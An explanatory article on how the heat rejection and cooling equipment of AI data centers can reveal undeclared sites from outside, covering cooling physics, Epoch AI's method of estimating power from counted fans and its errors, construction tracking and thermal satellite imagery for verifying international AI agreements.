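# Heat rejection and cooling signatures of concealed AI data centers

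## Why every megawatt of computing leaves as heat, and by which routes

Heat rejection is the removal of waste heat from a building into the surrounding air, water or ground. Data centers, which house large numbers of computers, reject a lot of heat because almost all the electricity that enters them turns into heat inside the machines. AI data centers, which train and run AI systems on specialized chips, concentrate that heat in an unusually small space. Most of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where an observer outside the building can see it, measure its temperature, or look for the water it uses. These traces make up the site's cooling signature.

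Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have drafted international agreements under which states would limit the computing power that anyone may use to develop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, offers governments annotated treaty language for stopping anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. Such agreements put AI chips under supervision, but they cover only the chips that the supervisors know about. A state could keep some chips in an undeclared site, a computing facility that it has not reported to the other parties, who would then need a way to find it from outside.

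Several proposals for verifying AI agreements would use cooling to identify data centers. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggested that high-resolution satellites could pick out specialized cooling units. They wrote that infrared cameras, which detect radiation from warm surfaces, looked "particularly promising" for sites that a state had concealed from ordinary cameras. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned that satellite images may not distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, but added that cooling "may be a key differentiator". They also expected thermal images to show whether a site is in use, since chips that run around the clock should keep its temperature within a narrow range. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and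 colleagues, 2025) lists satellite and aerial images, including infrared, among ways to find hidden sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues value satellite imagery because it needs no cooperation from the state under scrutiny. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found satellite surveillance in six of the eight proposals for AI agreements it compared, and named cooling infrastructure as the key feature that distinguishes data centers from other buildings.

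The same researchers have doubts. Baker and colleagues count images only as a supplement, among methods that are very limited in scope or that a determined state could get around. Wasil and colleagues say a state could evade imaging by building underground or by pumping the heat into a large body of water. Scher and Thiergart argue in an appendix for tracking chips instead of buildings, partly because they expect a state could fairly easily hide whatever distinguishes the cooling of an AI data center from that of an ordinary one. How convincing these doubts are depends largely on how much heat a site produces and how much machinery it needs to remove that heat.

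### Electricity in, heat out

By conservation of energy, the energy that enters a building over any period equals the energy that leaves it plus whatever the building has stored. An aluminum smelter sends out part of its electricity as chemical energy in the metal, but a data center sends out information, which carries almost no energy. The transmitter on an optical fiber emits a few thousandths of a watt of light, so even a hundred thousand outgoing fibers would carry away less than a kilowatt.

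Chips turn electricity into heat in their transistors, which act as switches. Each time a transistor flips, a small electric charge moves through material that resists its flow, and the resistance turns the charge's energy into heat. Some current also leaks through transistors that are off, and its energy becomes heat too. The result of the calculation is a pattern of charges in memory that holds negligible energy, so after a month of training a model, a chip holds about as much energy as it did at the start. The building's other equipment also turns its electricity into heat. Power supplies lose a few percent of the power they convert, and the walls absorb the light from the lamps.

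An operator can delay releasing the heat, but only briefly. A tank that could store one day's heat from a site giving off 120 megawatts (MW) would need about 250,000 cubic meters of water, or a hundred Olympic swimming pools, if the water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius.

Efficient software does not change this balance. Nvidia's H100, the chip the field usually uses as a reference point, draws up to about 700 watts, and at that draw it gives off 700 watts of heat whatever program it is running. A better program or chip gets more work out of each unit of energy. The operator can use that gain to do more computing at the same power, which leaves the heat unchanged, or to do the same computing at lower power, which reduces the heat by the same amount as the power.

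### Overhead, and an example site

Servers and network equipment use most of a data center's electricity, and their share is the IT power. The facility power is the total, which also includes cooling, power conversion and lighting. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of facility power to IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, a site uses 20 percent more power than its IT equipment alone.

Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs large AI data centers, put the combined IT power of 99 such sites at 15.7 gigawatts, with facility power 20 to 50 percent higher. A site's PUE varies with the weather because cooling uses more power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore distinguishes the usual PUE, averaged over a period, from peak PUE, the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT capacity. Its default peak PUE is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon,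 and 1.4 for everyone else. Average PUE can be much lower, as at Google's data centers, which averaged 1.09 in 2025.

A hypothetical site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 MW and gives off 120 MW of heat. The extra 20 MW also becomes heat, but some of it bypasses the cooling plant. For example, a transformer in the yard or a fan motor on the roof warms the outdoor air directly. The cooling plant therefore has to carry between 100 and 120 MW, a range that Epoch AI also uses in its estimates.

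### From the chip to the edge of the building

Heat flows unaided only from warmer things to cooler ones, so it leaves a data center through a series of progressively cooler stages. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the first stage in a modern AI data center as a metal plate on top of the chip with liquid coolant running through it. The coolant carries the heat out of the server cabinet to a heat exchanger, where it passes the heat through thin metal walls to a separate loop of water. The water then flows out of the computer rooms toward the outdoor equipment. The chip might be at 70 degrees, the coolant leaving it at 50 and the building's water at 40, although designs vary.

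Older and less dense data centers use air for the first step. Fans blow it over metal fins on the chips, and air conditioners cool it again, often by passing the heat to the same kind of building water loop. AI chips can be cooled this way too, as some H100s are, but air carries heat poorly. A cubic meter of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a cubic meter of air for the same rise in temperature. The newest AI cabinets draw about ten times the power of ordinary ones and produce more heat than fans can comfortably remove.

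Water can carry so much heat that a concealed data center needs only modest plumbing to move its heat around the site or some distance away, though releasing the heat at the far end is harder. To carry the example site's 120 MW with a temperature rise of 10 degrees, the water loop needs a flow of about 2.9 cubic meters a second. One pipe 1.4 meters across could carry all of it at an ordinary pumping speed of 2 meters a second.

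Whether heat can flow from the building to the outdoors on its own depends on the weather and on how cold the computers need their water. If the building's water has to be at 20°C and the outdoor air is at 35°C, it cannot, and the site needs a chiller, which is a very large refrigerator. In one half of the chiller, a low-pressure refrigerant boils and takes heat from the building's water. A compressor then squeezes the vapor, raising its temperature above that of the outdoor air. In the other half, the vapor condenses and releases the heat.

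The electricity that runs a chiller's compressor also becomes heat that must be removed. A chiller that moves five units of heat for each unit of electricity would need 20 MW to cool 100 MW of computers, and would send 120 MW outside. That 20 MW would use up the example site's whole overhead, which also has to cover pumps and lights. Sites with a low PUE therefore tend to run their chillers sparingly or do without them. This is easier with liquid-cooled chips, because their cold plates can often accept water at 30 degrees or more.

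### Cooling towers, chillers, dry coolers and rivers

A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporation. Pumps spray warm water over a honeycomb of plastic sheets while a fan draws air up through the sheets. A small part of the water evaporates, and each kilogram of vapor carries away about 2.4 megajoules, enough to cool more than 500 kilograms of water by one degree. The rest falls into a basin and returns to the building. A chiller usually sits between the tower and the computers, though the operator can often bypass it in cool weather.

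Evaporation lets a tower cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air if that air is dry enough. On a mild day, each kilogram of the warm, saturated air leaving the tower can carry about four times as much added heat as a kilogram of dry air warmed by 15 degrees. This makes the tower compact, with fewer and smaller fans than a radiator of the same capacity. Evaporation uses thousands of cubic meters of water a day at a 120 MW site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that towers and their large chillers become economic at a size of 5 to 10 MW.

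An air-cooled chiller combines the refrigerator and the radiator in one long box. Fans on top pull outdoor air across coils of hot refrigerant, cooling it without evaporating water. Because the compressor can raise the refrigerant's temperature well above that of the outdoor air, the chiller works even on the hottest afternoon in Texas. Rows of these units surround the buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. The chiller needs electricity for the compressor as well as the fans, and it takes up more land than a cooling tower because it has to move far more air. Koopmanschap and Barten found that manufacturers' standard data center designs of around 1 MW use the same kind of air-cooled chillers that cool hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

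A dry cooler has no compressor and works like a car radiator. The building's liquid runs through finned tubes, fans blow air past them, and the liquid returns to the computers. The cooler consumes almost no water and uses electricity only for fans and pumps. The liquid must stay warmer than the air, usually by several degrees, so on a 35-degree day the computers have to tolerate water at 40 degrees or more. A smaller temperature gap requires more tubing and air, so dry coolers take up a lot of room. They suit liquid-cooled chips in a cool climate. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists them at a campus on a former coal plant site on Lake Ontario in New York State.

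Once-through cooling releases heat into a river, a lake or the sea instead of the outdoor air. Pumps draw in water, pass it through a heat exchanger, and return it warmer. If the water warms by 10 degrees, the example site would need 2.9 cubic meters a second, the same flow as in its internal loop. Few methods use less electricity or land, and there are no fans to see. Data center operators seldom choose it, and Epoch AI mentions it only in a footnote, noting that warm discharges can harm aquatic life and that the US Clean Water Act regulates them. A government that wanted secrecy might weigh those objections differently. Wasil and colleagues had this method in mind when they wrote of pumping heat into a large body of water.

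Real buildings do not always fit these types. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. A large AI site can therefore lack a visible yard of cooling machines even when no one is trying to hide it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power per cabinet.

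### How much air 120 megawatts needs

Once-through cooling aside, the heat goes into the atmosphere near the site, and simple arithmetic gives the amount of air involved. For equipment that warms air without evaporating water, the flow is

volume per second = heat ÷ (density of air × heat capacity of air × temperature rise).

Air at 35 degrees Celsius weighs about 1.15 kilograms per cubic meter, and warming a kilogram of it by one degree takes about 1,005 joules. If the air warms by 15 degrees, each cubic meter carries off about 17,300 joules. The example site produces 120 million joules of heat a second, so it needs about 6,900 cubic meters of air a second, which weighs about eight tonnes.

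The temperature rise is the only one of these numbers a designer can choose, and changing it in either direction makes some part of the site harder to conceal. Air that warms by only 5 degrees is harder to pick out in a thermal image, but the site then needs about 21,000 cubic meters a second and three times the fan capacity. A rise of 30 degrees would cut the flow to about 3,500 cubic meters a second but make the exhaust much hotter. Air cannot leave a radiator hotter than the fluid inside, so reaching that temperature would take a very warm liquid loop or a chiller run hard.

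The air also needs large openings. For 7,000 cubic meters a second to leave at 3 meters a second, the vents need a total area of about 2,300 square meters, roughly a third of a soccer field, and the intakes need about the same. Through a single shaft with a cross-section of 50 square meters, the same flow would have to travel at 140 meters a second, faster than the wind in any hurricane. Large sites therefore put their cooling equipment in the open, on roofs and in yards. Epoch AI also notes that at such power densities, blowing hot air out of the sides of the building is not enough.

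A cooling tower would need perhaps a quarter as much air. That is still well over a thousand cubic meters a second, and the air would carry a lot of water vapor.

### What the heat reveals about computing power

An inspector who measured 120 MW of heat leaving a site would know roughly how much power the site draws. But the agreements set limits on computing, and estimating computing from power requires knowing which chips are inside.

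Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents. A collection of chips counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents if it can match the performance of 1,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, a measure oriented toward how developers train large models. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 actual H100s use about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip including the rest of the server. Other chips differ widely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and its *Google Omaha* covers one in Nebraska with several generations of Google's TPUs. Two more Epoch AI entries, *Core42 Lake Mariner* and *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, cover separate tenants of the campus on Lake Ontario. The table gives figures from the latest updates, made between August and November 2026. Its last column shows how much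 computing the example site's 100 MW of IT power would support with the same mix of chips.

| Site | Estimated chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | IT power per H100-equivalent | Computing at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW | 48,000 |
| Google Omaha | TPU v5e to v7 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.2 kW | 84,000 |
| Core42 Lake Mariner | Nvidia B200 | 72,000 | 58 MW | 0.8 kW | 124,000 |
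| Anthropic Lake Mariner | TPU v7 | 59,000 | 42 MW | 0.7 kW | 140,000 |

Including the overhead of the example site, the heat per H100-equivalent ranges from about 0.85 to 2.5 kilowatts. The same 120 MW could mean 48,000 H100-equivalents or nearly three times as many. The first building at Lake Mariner, with an estimated 20,000 H100-equivalents on 16 MW, has a quarter of Horinger's computing on less than a tenth of its power.

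These are estimates, and Epoch AI often infers the type of chip from what the owner could have bought at the time. But independent evidence supports the gap between Chinese and American hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compared a complete 384-processor Huawei system, which draws about 559 kilowatts, with a complete 72-chip Nvidia system, which draws 145 kilowatts, and found Nvidia's 2.3 times as efficient. In the table, Horinger and the Nvidia buildings at Lake Mariner differ by a factor of 2.6.

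Lake Mariner also shows that an estimate of computing capacity can change greatly while the expected heat stays the same. In July 2026 Epoch AI had a single entry for the campus, which projected 1,046,000 H100-equivalents on 436 MW once all the buildings were running. The two entries that replaced it total 599,000 H100-equivalents on the same 436 MW, so the drop of 447,000 came from changed assumptions about what the power would run. Epoch AI had the owners' press releases as well as satellite images, and an inspector studying a suspect building in a closed country would have less information.

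The range widens further over time because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI puts each building at Google Omaha at 79 MW of IT power. The first, which opened in 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The fifth, due in 2028, should hold about 400,000, yet the two would look much alike in a thermal image. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 every year. If that pace held for five years, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would need about 12 MW instead of 130.

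A limit set in chips or operations therefore corresponds to less heat over time, and some proposed limits are already very low. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's tabulation, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would begin monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. With overhead, 16 H100s give off about 25 kilowatts of heat, about as much as a household gas boiler.

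## Estimating a site's power from its visible cooling equipment

An analyst who cannot measure a suspect site's electricity use can often count its cooling machines. An operator has to install enough of them to remove all the heat on the hottest day it plans for, so their combined capacity gives a rough figure for the power the site can use. Epoch AI has developed a procedure for doing this with ordinary satellite photographs. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of its database, names cooling as a key reason outsiders can find large data centers. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team focuses on cooling because direct information about a site's power is often missing, and a power figure lets the team estimate both the computing inside and the cost of construction.

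### Recognizing the equipment

From above, a data center is a large box with a flat roof, like many warehouses and factories. Epoch AI distinguishes data centers from these by looking for three kinds of equipment together. Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top that sometimes show up only as dark holes, and they usually stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators are plain rectangles in a row along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. The substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside its own building, with cables coming out.

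The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database, adds practical rules. Generators have no fans on top, which distinguishes them from cooling units. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. These rules come mostly from American sites, and the analyst warns that equipment varies between companies and countries.

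The next step is to identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers have a few fans, each several meters across. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans in a grid, and those at OpenAI's site in Abilene have 24 fans each. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, so an analyst may see their cooling towers but not the chillers.

Counting fans requires sharp images, and Epoch AI recommends a resolution of 30 centimeters or finer. The Federation of American Scientists considers 50 centimeters enough for a site's main features, but expects the fans on air-cooled chillers to be distinct only in images finer than 30 centimeters. A tower fan 5.5 meters wide spans about 18 pixels at 30 centimeters and 11 at 50, while a chiller fan, typically a little under a meter wide, spans at most three even at 30 centimeters. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, which show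 cleared land and new roofs but no fans. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, which is affordable when the analyst already has a suspect site.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression to them, which is a formula that predicts one quantity from others. Here it predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features that an analyst can see from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space that the unit takes up. Chillers and cooling towers have separate formulas. Two more steps turn the capacity of one unit into the power of the site:

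IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat the cooling machines remove from equipment other than the computers, and should lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is Epoch AI's worked example. A satellite image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. Epoch AI reports that its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and checks this against a permit under which the towers can circulate 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

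144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, but the permit covers twice as many towers as the image. According to NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator, the 144,480 gallons a minute is the total for 14 towers at two buildings. Each tower has two sections that each circulate 5,160 gallons a minute. The seven towers of one building would therefore handle only 106 MW. Either Epoch AI's 210.5 MW covers both buildings, or its model overestimated by a factor of two.

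The first explanation fits the other evidence much better. Epoch AI's own entry for Omaha puts each building at 79 MW of IT power, and no operator would buy 210 MW of cooling for that. The fact sheet also lists 81 large diesel backup generators for the two buildings and the fuel they burn. At a typical efficiency of about 37 percent, they could supply some 220 MW, a reasonable amount for two buildings that together draw about 190 MW. So the match is probably correct, at about 15 MW per tower or 7.5 MW per fan.

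The match is still with a convention rather than with measured heat, because the permit gives only the water flow. Three gallons a minute carry 4,396 watts only if the tower cools the water by 5.6 degrees Celsius. If Google's towers cooled it by 8 degrees, the same flow would carry about 300 MW.

Dividing 210.5 MW of cooling by 158 MW of IT power gives a ratio of 1.33. That is higher than Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, so either the towers have spare capacity or the buildings can draw more power than the default implies.

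If the example site used the same towers, it would need eight of them, with sixteen fans in all, to reject its 120 MW of heat. An analyst who counted the towers and assumed an overhead of 1.1 would estimate 109 MW of IT power and, at a peak PUE of 1.2, 131 MW of facility power. With the overhead of 1.33 from Omaha, the estimate of IT power would drop to 90 MW. The site's true IT power is 100 MW. If the site used air-cooled chillers instead, it would need around sixty of the 24-fan kind, at roughly 2 MW each, with more than a thousand fans in all.

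Permits can also reveal planned equipment. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a public notice from July 2026, proposes to allow 24 more two-section towers at the Omaha site. At seven per building, that is enough for about three more buildings. The title is the name of the permit applicant, so a search of public records for "Google" could miss even a site that nobody is hiding from the government.

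### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI calls its estimates "near-perfect" in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. In other cases, it compared its estimates with evidence such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and they were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. These comparisons probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data after finding larger errors. A further analysis suggested that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

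Manufacturers' specifications allow for bigger errors, up to a factor of two in either direction. The same machine removes more heat if its fans turn faster or if the liquid inside is hotter relative to the outdoor air, and a photograph shows neither. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, but its reference cases are mostly commercial sites in the United States, where designers choose from similar products and face similar costs. A government trying to mislead an analyst could run its machines unusually hard.

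When a site's estimated power is 100 MW, its actual power is therefore between about 71 and 140 MW in four cases out of five. The number of chips is even less certain, because the sites compared earlier range from 0.7 to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At those rates, 71 to 140 MW could support 34,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

The range was wider at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave between 200 and 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The substations were a better guide. On a public satellite image, the local utility had labeled one as 8 MW and another, still planned, as 150 MW. The Federation's analyst saw a third of about the same size as the second and inferred another 150 MW. The utility's announcements put the total at 300 MW.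 The analyst's inference relied on the utility's label for the neighboring substation, and an analyst could not count on having such a label in a secretive country.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps when they are independent. For each building at Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, some from company reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

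Images of Colossus also showed that xAI had exceeded a legal limit on gas turbines. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the site by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. Because the limit was on the number of turbines and they stood in the open, they could be counted in the photographs without any model.

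### How Fairwater came out at 1.5 gigawatts

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The machines turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water. The engineer Glenn Lockwood instead calls them closed-loop dry coolers and says that they serve over 90 percent of the facility. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, 172 fans cool the water, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across. From above, these fans look very much like the 5.5-meter fans on Google's towers.

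Applying the Omaha figures to Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin comes close to reproducing the mistake. If capacity grows with fan area, a 6.1-meter tower fan should handle about 9.2 MW, and 172 of them about 1.6 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building's IT power at 369 MW. At a PUE of 1.2, the facility would draw about 440 MW, or 2.6 MW per fan. The tower estimate is about 3.6 times higher, which is close to the fourfold advantage that evaporation gives a tower's air.

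Epoch AI noticed the error because the resulting estimate was absurd. A smaller mix-up, at a site with only some dry coolers among its towers, could easily produce a plausible estimate. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake, taking cooling towers for dry coolers, and underestimate the site's power by the same factor. That mistake would be more useful to a state trying to conceal a data center.

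Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) estimated around a gigawatt for each building and described the site's estimates as more speculative than Epoch AI's others. The current estimate is less than half that and is based on company disclosures, regulatory filings and the likely chips. Epoch AI no longer lists its cooling model among the methods it used for the site.

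Air permits can help catch such errors. Droplets that escape from a cooling tower leave tiny mineral particles in the air, and NDEE attributes about 5 of the Omaha site's potential 7.5 tons of particles a year to the towers. Dry coolers produce no such droplets. Where there are no public permits, an analyst can look for water vapor above the fans or check whether the building is large enough for the power the model implies.

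### Buildings with no fans to count

Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside, but Epoch AI has still found some of them. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the team searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. It identified the buildings there by comparing their shape with that of an Amazon data center it had already found in Indiana. Their backup generators are also visible, and the Federation of American Scientists uses them as its example of what generators look like from above.

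The newest cabinets show why Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* describes one with 72 Nvidia chips that draws 120 kilowatts and relies entirely on liquid cooling. To cool it with air that warms by 15 degrees, fans would have to push about 7 cubic meters through it every second. The air would enter the cabinet's front, which is about 1.3 square meters, at more than 5 meters a second, compared with less than half a meter a second for an ordinary 10-kilowatt cabinet. Liquid cooling avoids the need for such fast airflow but usually requires outdoor machines with fans.

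But this is a forecast about what companies will find worthwhile. They pack chips closely to shorten the connections between them and save space. A government that cared more about secrecy could spread the same chips over ten times as many cabinets and keep cooling them with air. At 12 kilowatts per cabinet, the example site would need more than 8,000 cabinets instead of about 830. It would also need much more floor space and longer cables, and would still have to move thousands of cubic meters of air a second through openings in its walls or roof. Those openings would be harder to measure from above than a row of fans, and Epoch AI has no formula for them.

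### From construction to operation

A count of cooling units shows how much power a site could use, but not whether it is using any or when it will start.

The Federation of American Scientists tested how well images reveal a construction schedule at the Ajman data center, a 100 MW project by the developer Khazna in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed disturbed soil inside a marked-out perimeter. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and what appeared to be the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then postponed completion of the initial phase until December 2026.

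Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, while a state with an undeclared site would say nothing or lie about the building's purpose. The method works the same way in both cases, because an analyst can follow the construction in archived images. In images taken before the roof goes on, the analyst can sometimes tell from the foundations where the rows of cabinets will go. Builders install the cooling equipment after the roof and walls, so an analyst can estimate power from the fans only when the site is nearly ready.

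Ordinary satellite images can sometimes show cooling fans turning. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. A fan blade moves in that time, so a turning fan has colored fringes that a stationary one lacks. Epoch AI has used these fringes at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, as one sign that a building has begun to operate. It saw them on Building 1 in June 2025 and on Building 4 in May 2026. In March 2026, Building 4 already had its cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not yet count it as operating because there was a crane over the building and no vapor above the towers.

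In an image from August 18, 2026, some of the fans on Building 5 had the same colored fringes. Epoch AI concluded from the fringes and the finished construction that the building was operating, and nearly doubled its estimate of the campus's working IT power, from 87 to 170 MW. The fringes are good evidence that someone had switched the towers on, but weaker evidence for the full increase, because a half-empty building would also need some fans, and an operator testing new equipment would run them with few computers or none.

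Epoch AI also used the amount of cooling to help decide which parts of the campus to count. The west and south zones have enough cooling for AI computing, while the north zone does not. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) relies on Huawei's own documents to identify the machines' purpose. Those documents describe servers designed mainly to train and run large AI models.

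Stationary fans are weaker evidence than moving ones, because on a cold day an operator may need only a few of its fans and could stop the rest when a satellite is due. Fringes also depend on daylight and a clear sky, and they don't show how much heat is passing through the machine.

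## Using thermal infrared images to tell whether a site is running

A thermal infrared image is better evidence than a photograph that the computers inside a site are working, because cooling machines warm up only when they have heat to remove. A turning fan shows that a cooling machine is switched on, but not whether it is warm. Thermal images are much weaker evidence of how many computers the site contains.

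### The half percent that a satellite can see

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. For each square meter,

radiated power = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

The result is in watts, and the temperature is in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Emissivity measures how readily a material radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Paint, concrete and grass are above 0.9. Bare shiny metal can be below 0.1, so a hot metal duct may look cold from above because most of the radiation reaching the camera is reflected from the sky.

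Suppose the example site has 10,000 square meters of cooling equipment at 35 degrees Celsius, its surroundings are at 25 degrees, and everything has an emissivity of 0.95. The equipment radiates about 486 watts per square meter and the surroundings about 426. Over 10,000 square meters, the difference of 60 watts per square meter comes to 0.6 MW, or 0.5 percent of the 120 MW that the site rejects.

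Nearly all the rest of the heat leaves in moving air, which a thermal camera cannot detect. Nitrogen and oxygen emit almost no radiation at the wavelengths these cameras use. Engineers also choose wavelengths at which water vapor interferes little, so that satellites can image the ground.

Thermometers can measure the warm air directly. For Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), researchers drove cars fitted with fast temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four data centers around Phoenix, of 36 to 169 MW, between June and October 2025. Air left the cooling equipment 8 to 14 degrees warmer than its surroundings, somewhat less than the 15 degrees assumed earlier for the example site. Downwind air averaged only 0.7 to 0.9 degrees warmer than upwind air, and was at most 2.2 degrees warmer. The researchers could detect the difference up to about 500 meters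 from the perimeter. An inspector allowed to drive around a suspect site could therefore detect heat that a satellite would miss.

The temperature of the equipment is a poor guide to how many megawatts of heat a site rejects, because an operator with extra fans can run the metal cooler while the site still rejects 120 MW. Estimating the heat from the number of fans, an assumed air speed, and the temperature rise in the image is also unreliable. The image shows the temperature of the metal rather than the air, and if the assumed speed is wrong by a factor of two, the estimate will be too.

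Cooling towers are even harder to detect. On a dry 35-degree afternoon, the moist air leaving a busy tower might be 28 degrees. The tower would then look colder than the sunlit ground around it, and an analyst searching for hot spots would miss it.

### Pixel size and the available satellites

A thermal sensor records one value for each pixel, roughly the average over everything inside it. If 1,000 square meters of equipment is 15 degrees warmer than its surroundings and lies within a pixel 100 meters wide, it covers a tenth of the pixel and raises the reading by 1.5 degrees. If the equipment straddles the corner where four pixels meet, each reading may rise by only 0.4 degrees. An analyst also cannot determine the size and temperature of the source from the reading, because 5,000 square meters of roof that is 3 degrees warmer than its surroundings would produce the same 1.5-degree rise.

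The free thermal images with the longest record come from the American Landsat satellites. Landsat 8 and 9 each pass over a site every 16 days, in mid-morning, and their thermal pixels are 100 meters wide. The downloadable files are resampled to 30-meter pixels, which adds no detail. ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument installed on the International Space Station in 2018, has pixels of about 70 meters. The station passes over a site at different hours on different days, but its orbit excludes places far beyond 53 degrees north or south, including much of Russia. SDGSAT-1, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched in 2021, has 30-meter thermal pixels and also takes images at night. Its operator, a state institution, could withhold images of a Chinese site.

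The sharpest commercial thermal images come from SatVu, a British company, and have pixels 3.5 meters across. The table shows how the same 1,000 square meters of warm equipment would affect a single pixel of each sensor.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Band | Revisit by design | Rise in one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | Long-wave | 8 days for the pair | 1.5 degrees |
| ECOSTRESS | about 70 m | Long-wave | A few days, at varying hours | 3 degrees |
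| SDGSAT-1 | 30 m | Long-wave | About 11 days | Up to 15 degrees |
| HotSat-2 and HotSat-3 | 3.5 m | Mid-wave | Several times a day, once the whole fleet is in orbit | 15 degrees, across about 80 pixels |

SatVu uses the mid-wave band, at about 3 to 5 micrometers, partly because a telescope of a given size resolves detail two or three times finer there than in the long-wave band. Mid-wave emission also rises faster with temperature, by about 4 percent per degree near room temperature, compared with 1.5 percent for long-wave. But sunlight also contains mid-wave radiation. At midday, a surface that reflects a quarter of the sunlight can reflect nearly as much mid-wave radiation as it emits, so mid-wave images are easier to interpret at night.

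SatVu has had few satellites in orbit so far. Its first, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023 (eoPortal, *HotSat / SatVu*). HotSat-2 did not launch until March 2026 (Payload, *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*), so the company could take no new images for more than two years. HotSat-2 was in commercial service by the end of June (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026), and SatVu released the first images from HotSat-3 in December (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026). The European Space Agency (ESA) describes a constellation able to measure any building on Earth several times a day, which would take the eight satellites SatVu plans rather than the current two.

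Governments may soon have more choice of thermal imagery. The company Hydrosat is developing high-resolution thermal imaging for states that want their own surveillance, according to *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026).

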